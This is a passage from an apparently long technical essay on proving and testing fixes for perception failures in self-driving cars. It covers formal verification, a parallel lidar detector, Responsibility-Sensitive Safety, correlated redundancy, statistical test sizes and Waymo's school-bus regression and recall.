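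Other groups build the image model differently. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that latent variables exist to make generated images diverse, whereas verification requires a small set of images with a clear physical meaning. Its alternative is a generator that produces exactly one image for each position. This makes verification easier, but Akinwande and colleagues object that it leaves out the variation in light and weather that makes the problem hard. Estornell and colleagues calculate sets of possible images from geometric changes and prove that these sets include every image those changes can cause. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) derives the generator's parameters from the geometry of the camera and the object, without training. This removes the doubt about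 what a trained generator has learned, but it suits a rigid object of known shape better than a fallen rider.

A camera model needs one more quantity, such as visibility, to represent fog. To represent a fallen motorcyclist, it would need the rider's pose, clothing and size, the position of the motorcycle, the road surface and the light, and the generator would have to render all their combinations accurately. This is possible in principle, but the published proofs are far from covering such a case. Engineers don't know which quantities matter in a one-off miss, so they have no range of values to verify.

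### A simple detector beside the network

Engineers can also prove properties of a simpler program and use it to check the network. Bansal and colleagues reason that to avoid hitting an object, a car needs only the distance to the object and the stretch of road it blocks, not the type of object.

Bansal and colleagues analyze Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm that uses geometry and has no trained parts. A lidar measures distance with a vertical stack of laser beams. The algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which has to hit the road, and works upward. On a flat road, a line between the points where two neighboring beams land is nearly horizontal. If the line's angle changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair to the next, the algorithm marks the higher point as an obstacle. They use the beam angles to derive the smallest obstacle height that the algorithm is certain to detect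 at each distance.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, run this detector beside a learned one. If the simple detector finds an obstacle on a collision course that the learned one has missed, the car brakes. They prove that the car always stops in time for a stationary obstacle if its speed stays below

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the car's braking deceleration, L the delay before it brakes, and D the distance available for stopping. In their simulation, a is 7.5 m/s², L is 0.01 seconds and the obstacle is the back of a car, 0.75 meters high. The resulting speed limit is 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 meters.

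The paper's rule of thumb is that haze reduces a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 meters, so haze leaves 10 meters, which lowers the speed limit in the formula to about 12 m/s (44 km/h). Dense fog leaves 1 meter, but the lowest beam first reaches the road at 3.9 meters. The algorithm then has no point on the road to start from, so the guarantee does not hold at any speed.

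The fallen motorcyclist is a better case for this detector, because the detector works on height and doesn't have to recognize a person in an unusual position. With the lidar that the robotaxi company Waymo used for its public recordings, it is certain to detect objects 0.5 meters high out to 75 meters. A person lying flat may be only half that high, so the range of certain detection is shorter and the car has to drive more slowly. The detector can also catch one-off misses by the learned network, whatever their cause.

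Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings. The scenes contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, counting each object once per frame. According to an automatic check, the detector located 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had located those too. They attributed 153 of the mismatches to inaccurate labels and the other 10 to the detector splitting one vehicle into two. This is a strong result, but it depends on the researchers' own judgment of the 2 percent of cases in doubt, and the test included no bad weather.

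They also ran 2,400 simulations and, in a third of them, deleted a vehicle ahead from the learned detector's output. Below the calculated speed limit, the worst outcomes in those runs were the same as for a car that braked from the first moment.

The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and the only response is to brake. The analysis covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but the working detector then groups points into objects and filters out noise, and these later steps could discard an obstacle it had already found. The simple detector also raises some false alarms, which cause unnecessary braking.

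Bansal and colleagues justify the design by calling neural networks inherently unverifiable. That is a fair description of the large detectors that cars use now, but not of all networks, since Katz and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues verify small ones.

### Limits on where the car drives

Engineers can make some premises true by restricting where and when the car operates. For example, if a proof covers fog with at least 100 meters of visibility, the car can slow down or pull over when visibility drops below that. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is allowed to operate.

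Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, propose dividing this domain into many small regions, each with strict limits on conditions such as road grip and slope. The reason is that braking distances vary enormously. With a friction coefficient μ on a downhill slope of angle θ, a car can brake at most at

a = g · (μ cos θ − sin θ)

where g is 9.81 m/s². On a flat, dry road with μ = 0.8, the car can stop from 15 m/s in about 14 meters. On a 5 percent downhill slope with ice and μ = 0.1, it needs about 230 meters. A car that always kept the distance for an icy hill would be safe in both places, but few people would want to use it.

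Dividing the domain into regions allows a separate proof for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right region. If it treats an icy road as dry on one trip in 10,000, the proof for dry roads doesn't apply to that trip.

Excluding a condition works best when it lasts a while and the car can measure it, as with fog or rain. A fallen rider appears without warning, so a company could exclude that scenario only by keeping its cars off roads with motorcycles. Lower speed limits would at least reduce the harm. Popov and colleagues use 15 m/s as the speed above which collisions between cars are likely to cause severe injuries. For a one-off miss, nobody knows which condition to exclude.

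### What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proves

Mobileye's formal driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), also provide a guarantee outside the perception network. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines safe distances and how a car must respond when a distance becomes unsafe. It proves that no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules. A single car can't prevent every collision, because others may still hit it, so the aim for one car is never to cause an accident.

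For a car following another, the minimum distance is

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + ρ · a)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car brakes at b or harder, and the front car at no more than B. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the distance is about 40 meters.

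The planning software applies the rule to the distance that the perception system reports. If the front car is 30 meters away and the system reports 45, the software can satisfy the rule even though the car is too close. If the system misses a fallen rider, the car can hit the rider even though the software followed every rule for an empty road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explicitly assume perfect sensing when they develop their planning method, and they treat sensing errors as a separate problem.

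Koopman and colleagues examined the rules in a joint project with Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, and found a flaw in the distance formula. The formula compares the places where the two cars come to rest, so the distance it gives can be too short to prevent a collision while they are still braking. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and the rear car responds after one second without accelerating. It then brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car brakes at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a minimum distance of zero because the rear car would stop in less space. But the front car slows down during the rear car's response time, so the rear car needs a gap of 4 meters to avoid a collision. Koopman and colleagues provide a corrected formula. A specification can thus be wrong even when the proof is sound, and other people can find the mistake if a company publishes its rules.

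### Two channels and the billion-hour target

Redundancy can protect against a perception failure that engineers can't describe. If two separate channels each detect obstacles, a miss by one does no harm as long as the other works.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours and argue that society will expect machines to do a thousand times better. That gives a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing a whole system against this target would take at least a billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles. Two independent channels need far less. If each fails with probability 10^(−4.5) in a given hour, or about once in 31,600 hours, both fail in the same hour with probability

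10^(−4.5) · 10^(−4.5) = 10⁻⁹

Engineers then only have to test each channel against its own, much higher failure rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of 100,000 hours of recordings.

All of this depends on the channels failing independently. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate what happens if they don't. Let p be each channel's failure probability and ρ the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. (This ρ has nothing to do with the response time in RSS.) The probability that both fail is

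p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

Even a small correlation outweighs the first term, because p² is so much smaller than p:

| Correlation ρ | Probability that both fail in an hour | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours |
| 0.001 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 31 million hours |
| 0.01 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 million hours |
| 0.25 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 126,000 hours |
| 0.5 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 63,000 hours |

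With a correlation of 0.5, two channels fail together about half as often as one fails alone. Even with a correlation of 0.001, the joint failure rate is about 33 times the target.

When failures are rare, ρ is very nearly the probability that one channel fails given that the other has, so a correlation of 0.001 means that the channels share about one failure in a thousand. A single reproducible failure can raise the correlation above that. Suppose a car meets a fallen motorcyclist once in ten million hours, and both channels miss every such rider. These misses make up only 0.3 percent of each channel's failures, but they alone raise the joint failure rate to 100 times the target. Redundancy is therefore a good defense against one-off misses only after engineers have removed the reproducible failures that the channels share.

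### Measured correlations

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often pairs of neural networks fail together when classifying handwritten letters or small photographs. The two networks in each pair differed in design, random starting parameters, training images, or all three.

Pairs of networks trained on the same images had error correlations of about 0.71 on letters and 0.74 on photographs. Training them on separate images lowered the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.66, while giving them different designs or starting points made hardly any difference. Even with separate images, when one network misread a letter, the other misread it about 62 percent of the time.

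The correlation was highest, close to 1, on the eighth of the images where the networks were most confident. On the eighth where they were least confident, it was between about 0.2 and 0.5. Wrong labels in the test set might explain part of this, since two good networks would both disagree with the same wrong label. But if the pattern also holds on the road, a second network of the same kind would help least with confident mistakes.

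Gottschalk and colleagues also trained pairs of networks to make different mistakes by penalizing each network for repeating the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. Stronger penalties lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 percent.

Different views of the same object worked better. Five networks each received a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a rough stand-in for different sensors. Their average correlation was about 0.25. Individually, the networks were right on 70 to 82 percent of the digits, but at least one of the five was right on 97 percent.

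These experiments used small networks that were wrong on roughly 10 to 35 percent of images. A car's channels should fail thousands of times less often, and their failures could be more or less correlated. Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. But the results show that engineers can't assume two networks will fail independently just because they were trained separately.

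### Mobileye's case for different sensors

Mobileye's answer is to give one channel only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each channel builds a complete model of the surroundings, and the company applies RSS to each model separately. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) contrasts this design with sensor fusion, in which a system combines data from all its sensors into one model. To check that each channel can drive alone, Mobileye ran a separate fleet of test cars for each, equipped with only that channel's sensors.

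The physical argument is reasonable. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar, and a reflection that hides a pedestrian's outline in an image doesn't change the distance a lidar measures. Mobileye's successful radar tests with a dummy lying on the road suggest that radar need not share a camera network's weakness with fallen people. Different sensors are probably least likely to share one-off misses, since these depend on accidental details of one sensor's data.

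Some causes of failure still affect both channels. Dense fog weakens cameras and lidar together, leaving the car to rely mostly on radar. A parked truck can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on the car. If the same annotators label the training data for both channels, their mistakes can affect both. In Mobileye's 2020 post, Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment, but the post includes no measured correlation between the channels.

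To show that ρ is about as small as p, engineers would need roughly 3/p failures of one channel, or about 95,000, none of which the other shares. At one failure every 31,600 hours, that would take 3 billion hours. Gottschalk and colleagues also conclude, by a different route, that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, which is the work that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

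Redundancy can also increase false alarms, because a car that brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle brakes for the false alarms of both. Requiring both channels to agree reduces false alarms, but then a miss by either channel is enough to cause a crash.

Engineers can look for shared failures with less effort by testing both channels on the same staged scenes, such as a dummy lying beside a guard rail at night. If both channels repeatedly fail on a scene, the failure is reproducible, and engineers can work on it like any other. This search can reveal shared weaknesses but can't rule out others.

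## What counts as evidence that a fix has worked

After engineers change a network, they need evidence that the failure has become rarer on the road, not only on the recording that revealed it. The main evidence comes from held-out variations, which are variations of the repaired scenario that played no part in making or choosing the fix. The table places them among the other kinds of evidence, from the easiest to obtain to the hardest:

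| Evidence | What it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The network passes on the original recording | The change had no effect on that clip | The network memorized the clip |
| It passes on held-out variations | It learned only its training examples | The variations share a cue that real scenes lack |
| It passes on real instances recorded after the change | It learned something peculiar to the test material | It got worse at something else |
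| Nothing else got worse | The change replaced one failure with another, among the cases tested | The rest of the car's software mishandles the correct output |
| The failure stays away in use | The correct output doesn't reach the brakes in time | The scenario hasn't come up yet, or nobody noticed the failure |

Rerunning the system on the recording of the original failure is a weak test of a fix, because a provable repair is guaranteed to pass and a retrained system usually passes too. A fix can also look good in development and still fail in use. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, kept driving past stopped school buses after the company changed the software.

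Real instances should date from after the change because engineers can't have trained on a recording that didn't exist yet. If any car in the fleet records a fallen motorcyclist, engineers can run the new network on that recording, even if the network wasn't in the car at the time. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a car's own actions affect what its cameras record. A car that brakes earlier will record slightly different views.

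Planning software is much harder to test this way, because other road users react to what the car does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if a company tried to prove its planning software safe by driving, changing one line of code would mean starting the driving again. A company that retrains its perception network can reuse its recordings, as long as it hasn't trained the network on them.

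### How many clean variations are enough

Suppose a network misses 30 percent of fallen riders. Engineers retrain it, run it on n held-out variations and see no failures. If the new failure rate is r and the variations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on r is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

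The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 variations without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the scenario's failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1 percent.

This means that a system with a rate above 1 percent would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 1 percent.

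Engineers who want to show only that the network has improved need far fewer variations. Nine with no failures are enough to show a failure rate below the original 30 percent, and 99 are enough to show a tenfold improvement, to below 3 percent. If any variations fail, the test has to be larger. To show a rate below 1 percent, engineers need 299 variations with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two.

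A test of 1/r variations is too short to rule out a failure rate of r. For example, a network that fails on 1 percent of variations has about a 37 percent chance of passing a test of 100. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a similar result for driving: an unsafe system tested for its average time between accidents has at least a 13.5 percent chance of having none during the test.

The old network should be run on the same test as the new one. If it misses about 90 of the 300 riders, the held-out variations are as hard as the scenes in which engineers first measured the failure. If it misses only 10, the variations are too easy, and the new network's clean result is much weaker evidence that the fix worked.

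### The same test on the road

Engineers who relied on driving alone would have to wait for fallen riders to appear. Suppose a car meets one once per million hours. A network that misses 30 percent of them fails once per 3.3 million hours. A tenfold improvement would lower the miss rate to 3 percent, or 0.03 failures per million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes

3 / (0.03 per million hours) = 100 million hours

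without a failure. The cars would meet about 100 fallen riders in that time, almost exactly the number of variations needed offline. The difference is that each rider takes a million hours to appear on the road, whereas a computer can process a recorded one in seconds.

A test of 100 million driving hours would take 137 years with a fleet of 100 cars, each driving 20 hours a day. It would take only 100 days with a million customers' cars, each driving an hour a day, but this would put other road users at risk. If the fix had not worked at all, the customers' cars would fail to detect about 30 fallen riders during the test.

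### Why one-off misses need a different measure

Held-out variations are a useful test of the fix for fallen riders because the old network failed on so many of them. They are much less useful for a non-reproducible failure. Suppose a reflection once hid a pedestrian's outline, and the network misses pedestrians in similar scenes at its ordinary rate of 0.1 percent. The old network would then have had a 74 percent chance of passing 300 variations without a failure, so engineers learn almost nothing about the fix if the new network passes them.

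When a failure can't be reproduced, engineers can only check whether the system's overall failure rate has fallen, and a single fix hardly changes that rate. Even if a fix removed a tenth of all failures, engineers would need to record roughly 1,200 failures before the change, and drive for as long after it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. At one failure per million hours, that means 1.2 billion hours of driving before the change and another 1.2 billion after it.

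Larger improvements are much easier to detect. If a second sensor halved the overall failure rate, about 40 failures before the change would be enough to detect the improvement. Engineers can also count misses on stored recordings, which are far more common than failures that affect the car's driving. The overall failure rate is therefore a reasonable way to judge changes that prevent many one-off misses, such as a better camera or more training data, but not a patch for a single frame.

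### When 300 variations count as fewer

The 3/n rule assumes independent variations. Suppose engineers take 30 scenes of fallen riders and make ten versions of each by changing the brightness. If the versions of a scene always pass or fail together, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and a clean result shows a failure rate below about 10 percent, not 1 percent. If brightness sometimes changes the outcome, the limit is between 1 and 10 percent. A clean result can't show how strongly the versions depend on each other, because there are no failures to compare.

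*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives conservative bounds that don't require the tests to be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a self-driving car whose failures may come in runs over successive miles. For held-out variations, the simplest protection is to use more scenes and count each scene once.

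Engineers also have to split training and test data by scene rather than by frame. If neighboring frames from one clip end up in both sets, the network can pass the test by memorizing.

Reusing a test set weakens it in another way. Suppose engineers try 20 candidate fixes, all of which still fail on 3 percent of fallen riders, and test each on the same 100 held-out variations. Each candidate has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 100. If the candidates fail on different variations, the chance that at least one passes is about 62 percent. Engineers who release that one will believe they have achieved a tenfold improvement.

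If the developers choose the 20 candidate fixes in advance, they can correct for testing that many by using 197 variations instead of 99. The correction fails if they look at which variations one candidate missed and adjust the next, because they are then using the test set to develop the fix. They need new variations for the final test, ideally ones that a separate team has kept from them.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly objected to scenario testing in 2017, warning that companies could overfit a car to the scenarios in its test. If a car passes those scenarios, they wrote, the argument that it will also handle similar ones is "weak at best." They were discussing driving decisions, but the warning applies equally to Mobileye's more recent method of naming perception failures and training on them. Testing on new held-out variations answers part of the objection because it directly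 checks whether the fix works on scenes similar to the training examples.

### Simulated scenes after a change

Engineers can generate as many new variations as they like, but they need to know that the network treats them like real ones. A check made before the fix doesn't establish this for the fixed network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a driving simulator that accurately predicts one driving program's accident rate. A new program may behave in an odd way that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not include their reaction, so its accuracy for the old program doesn't guarantee accuracy for the new one.

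The same problem can arise in perception. Suppose the old network misses 30 percent of both generated and real fallen riders, so the generator looks accurate. Engineers then train the network on generated riders, and it learns to recognize the unnaturally smooth edges the generator gives them. It now detects every generated rider but still misses 20 percent of real ones.

A small number of real instances would expose this. A network that misses 20 percent of real riders has less than a 5 percent chance of detecting 14 in a row. Engineers can therefore use hundreds of generated variations to estimate a low failure rate and a few dozen real instances to check that the estimate applies on the road. If the network detects all of 30 real riders, that result directly shows only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent, so any claim of a lower rate still depends on the generator.

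### Finding new failures

The 3/n rule also applies to regressions. If engineers find none in a million independent recordings, regressions affect fewer than about three in a million similar recordings.

Ordinary recordings contain very few rare scenes, so they can't show whether the new network can still detect, say, an airplane on the road. Engineers can keep the held-out variations from every earlier fix and run them again after each change. But requiring zero failures in every scenario would reject good networks. With 1,000 scenarios of 300 variations each, and a 0.1 percent chance of failure on each variation, about 260 scenarios will show at least one failure even if nothing got worse. It is better to compare the old and new networks on each variation and investigate scenarios where new failures cluster.

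Records from the road need similar detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can block a car's planned maneuver. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening for no reason. If the log records only the number of failures, an assessor doesn't know how many were of each type. Salako and Muhammad found that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

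A perception fix could cause the same confusion. If retraining makes the network more likely to report a person, four missed riders might become four false alarms, and the total would stay the same. Salako and Muhammad also note that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, which adds uncertainty.

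Sometimes a system's record on the road is almost the only evidence of whether a fix has worked. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a US recall of a driving automation system after at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. The recall responded to a pattern of crashes, not to a specific reproducible defect, so the number of later crashes is probably the main evidence of whether the remedy worked.

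### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

Long before self-driving cars, aviation engineers faced the problem of proving that software almost never fails. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

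Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then asked whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the testing. Reliability growth models use a program's falling failure rate to predict how reliable it will be after further fixes. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. Extending that trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

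Faster testing helps only some systems. If a program handles one input per minute and engineers can test it 1,000 times faster than it normally runs, the wait for the last bug in the first program falls to 42 years, though this is for a somewhat easier target. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs per second and usually has little spare computing power, so engineers can't speed up its tests nearly as much.

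Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. If engineers have no reason to favor any particular failure rate beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only a 50 percent chance of running for another t hours without failing. For a further period of s hours, the chance is

t / (t + s)

A clean record of 19 million hours therefore gives 95 percent confidence in only the next million hours.

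Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* uses the same kind of arithmetic to argue against validating a whole car by driving. It estimates that human drivers have one accident with injuries per 50,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis driving five hours a day would have one such accident every day if it were ten times better than people, and about one every quarter if it were 1,000 times better. Mobileye considers 1,000 times better the minimum for a business. That means no more than one accident per 50 million hours, and engineers would need 150 million hours without an accident to show it with 95 percent confidence. Mobileye gives this as a reason for its two separate perception channels.

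These limits apply to a system's total failure rate. They are much less severe for a single reproducible failure, because engineers can test the scenario without waiting for it to occur. If fallen riders appear once per million hours, and 300 test variations without a failure show that the system fails less than 1 percent of the time, this scenario causes less than one failure per 100 million hours. Showing a rate below one per billion hours would take about 3,000 variations without a failure. The calculation depends on a good estimate of how often fallen riders appear, and it doesn't cover scenarios that nobody has found.

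### Using what engineers already know

Bayesian methods combine test results with what people had good reason to believe beforehand, which can reduce the amount of testing. But an optimistic belief can influence the conclusion more than the tests do. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk with conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the failure rate is at most ε." The method then uses whichever detailed set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the least confidence.

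Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the less strict limit that the assessor wants to prove. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the rate of fatal accidents. Human drivers in the United States had about one death per 92 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, a company needs:

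| Belief before the test that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Not used (the 3/n rule) | 275 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 10 percent | 476 million |

The method can also require more miles than ordinary statistics when failures occur. After 43 deaths, a company with the 90 percent belief would need 79 billion miles to show that its death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, compared with 5 billion in the standard calculation.

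For a perception fix, the initial belief could come from the company's record. Suppose that 90 percent of earlier fixes made in the same way brought the scenario failure rate below 0.1 percent. By the formula, engineers then need 83 clean variations to show a rate below 1 percent, instead of 299. If only half of the earlier fixes reached that rate, they need 326. A company that has never measured its earlier fixes on new scenes has little basis for either belief.

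### What old evidence is worth after a fix

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that miles driven before an update may no longer indicate safety afterward. A company that followed this strictly would have to discard millions of miles of evidence every time it retrained its network.

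Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the evidence from the old version the company can keep. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim with the 90 percent belief. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. With 99 percent certainty, it needs another 19 million miles. With 80 percent certainty, it needs another 170 million, more than the original test required.

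In their calculation, beyond a certain point, more clean miles with the old version also reduce confidence in the new one. An almost perfect old version is harder to match, and the stated belief is too vague to rule out this effect. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes the problem by using a stronger belief, that the new version is probably no worse however good the old one is. If φ is the probability of this, even unlimited clean experience with the old version guarantees a confidence of only φ when the new version is introduced.

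Suppose a company's record shows that one fix in 20 makes the system worse, so φ is 95 percent. Before the new version is tested, confidence that its failure rate is below 1 percent is at most 95 percent. If the assessor's stricter limit ε is 0.01 percent, raising the guaranteed confidence to 99 percent takes at least 166 failure-free trials of the new version.

The stronger belief is easier to justify for some changes than for others. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor, which can prevent failures but should rarely cause them. Retraining offers no such assurance because it can alter the output on any frame. A local patch like Fu and Li's comes closer to providing that assurance.

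Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply similar reasoning to a car that has driven through winter and continues into summer. In their example, the assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 clean summer ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the software itself for future work.

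### What companies and regulators require

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a developer approves a new release. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria, several of which bear directly on a fix:

- In collision tests, Waymo compares the car with a benchmark such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score.
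- It predicts the release's collision rate and compares it with a human benchmark and with earlier releases, so that it can detect regressions.
- For scenarios that could cause severe injuries, it considers how well the car performs and how quickly new scenarios are still appearing.
- It investigates the root cause of reported bugs and has to decide what to do about every one within the scope of the release.
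- After release, it monitors the fleet and can suspend all or part of the service.

The teams responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as starting with part of the fleet, limiting the total mileage or allowing more driving in one city than another. A limited start makes sense because a clean record predicts little, and it restricts the harm while evidence about the new version accumulates.

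Waymo told CleanTechnica that it applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates as it did to the original system (*Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*, 2025). But Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Without targets, outsiders can't tell how many variations a fix has to pass or how many regressions Waymo would accept. CleanTechnica also reports that the inspection company TÜV SÜD has audited how Waymo manages its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough. The audit covered Waymo's processes and did not repeat its tests.

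In September 2026, Waymo still referred readers to the twelve criteria. It also reported 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. These figures are strong evidence about the service as a whole. But Waymo changed its software many times over that distance, so they are weaker evidence about the latest release and can't show whether a particular fix worked.

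Two documents guide how developers argue that learned systems are safe. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in vehicles. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, describes how to build and examine a safety case. Salako and Muhammad treat both as current in August 2026. Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600 leaves the developer to define "safe" and justify the definition, so a developer can follow the standard and still choose a weak test for a fix.

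Governments are beginning to require such arguments. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management, conduct credible tests and present structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also equip vehicles to store driving data, and monitor and report how the vehicles perform in service. This monitoring can reveal whether a failure returns after the manufacturer has finished testing a fix.

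US medical regulation goes further in letting a manufacturer get a change authorized before making it. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to grant this authorization in December 2022. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer to submit a plan in which it describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a retrained network passes the tests in the authorized plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The manufacturer therefore has to set the pass mark before it sees the results, which makes it harder to adjust the test until the fix passes.

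## A fix that did not hold: robotaxis and stopped school buses

In November 2025, Waymo updated its robotaxis to stay stopped for school buses. Within weeks, cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, recorded more violations. A year later, federal regulators were still asking whether the update was adequate.

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading students. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, called a stop arm, from its left side.

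### The Atlanta incident and the update

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. A media report led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to open an inquiry on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that similar incidents had likely happened before, given that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

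That October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the cause they found:

1. The driving software tries not to block priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses.
2. A release dated August 20, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.
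3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. It then moved off while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

By Waymo's account, the rule about priority vehicles had caused no such behavior before the August release. The failure was therefore a regression.

On October 30, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. The company installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. The updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus.

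### The school district's count

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News. Its drivers had not reported any Waymo violations. The district found the violations when it reviewed its footage after the Atlanta incident, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

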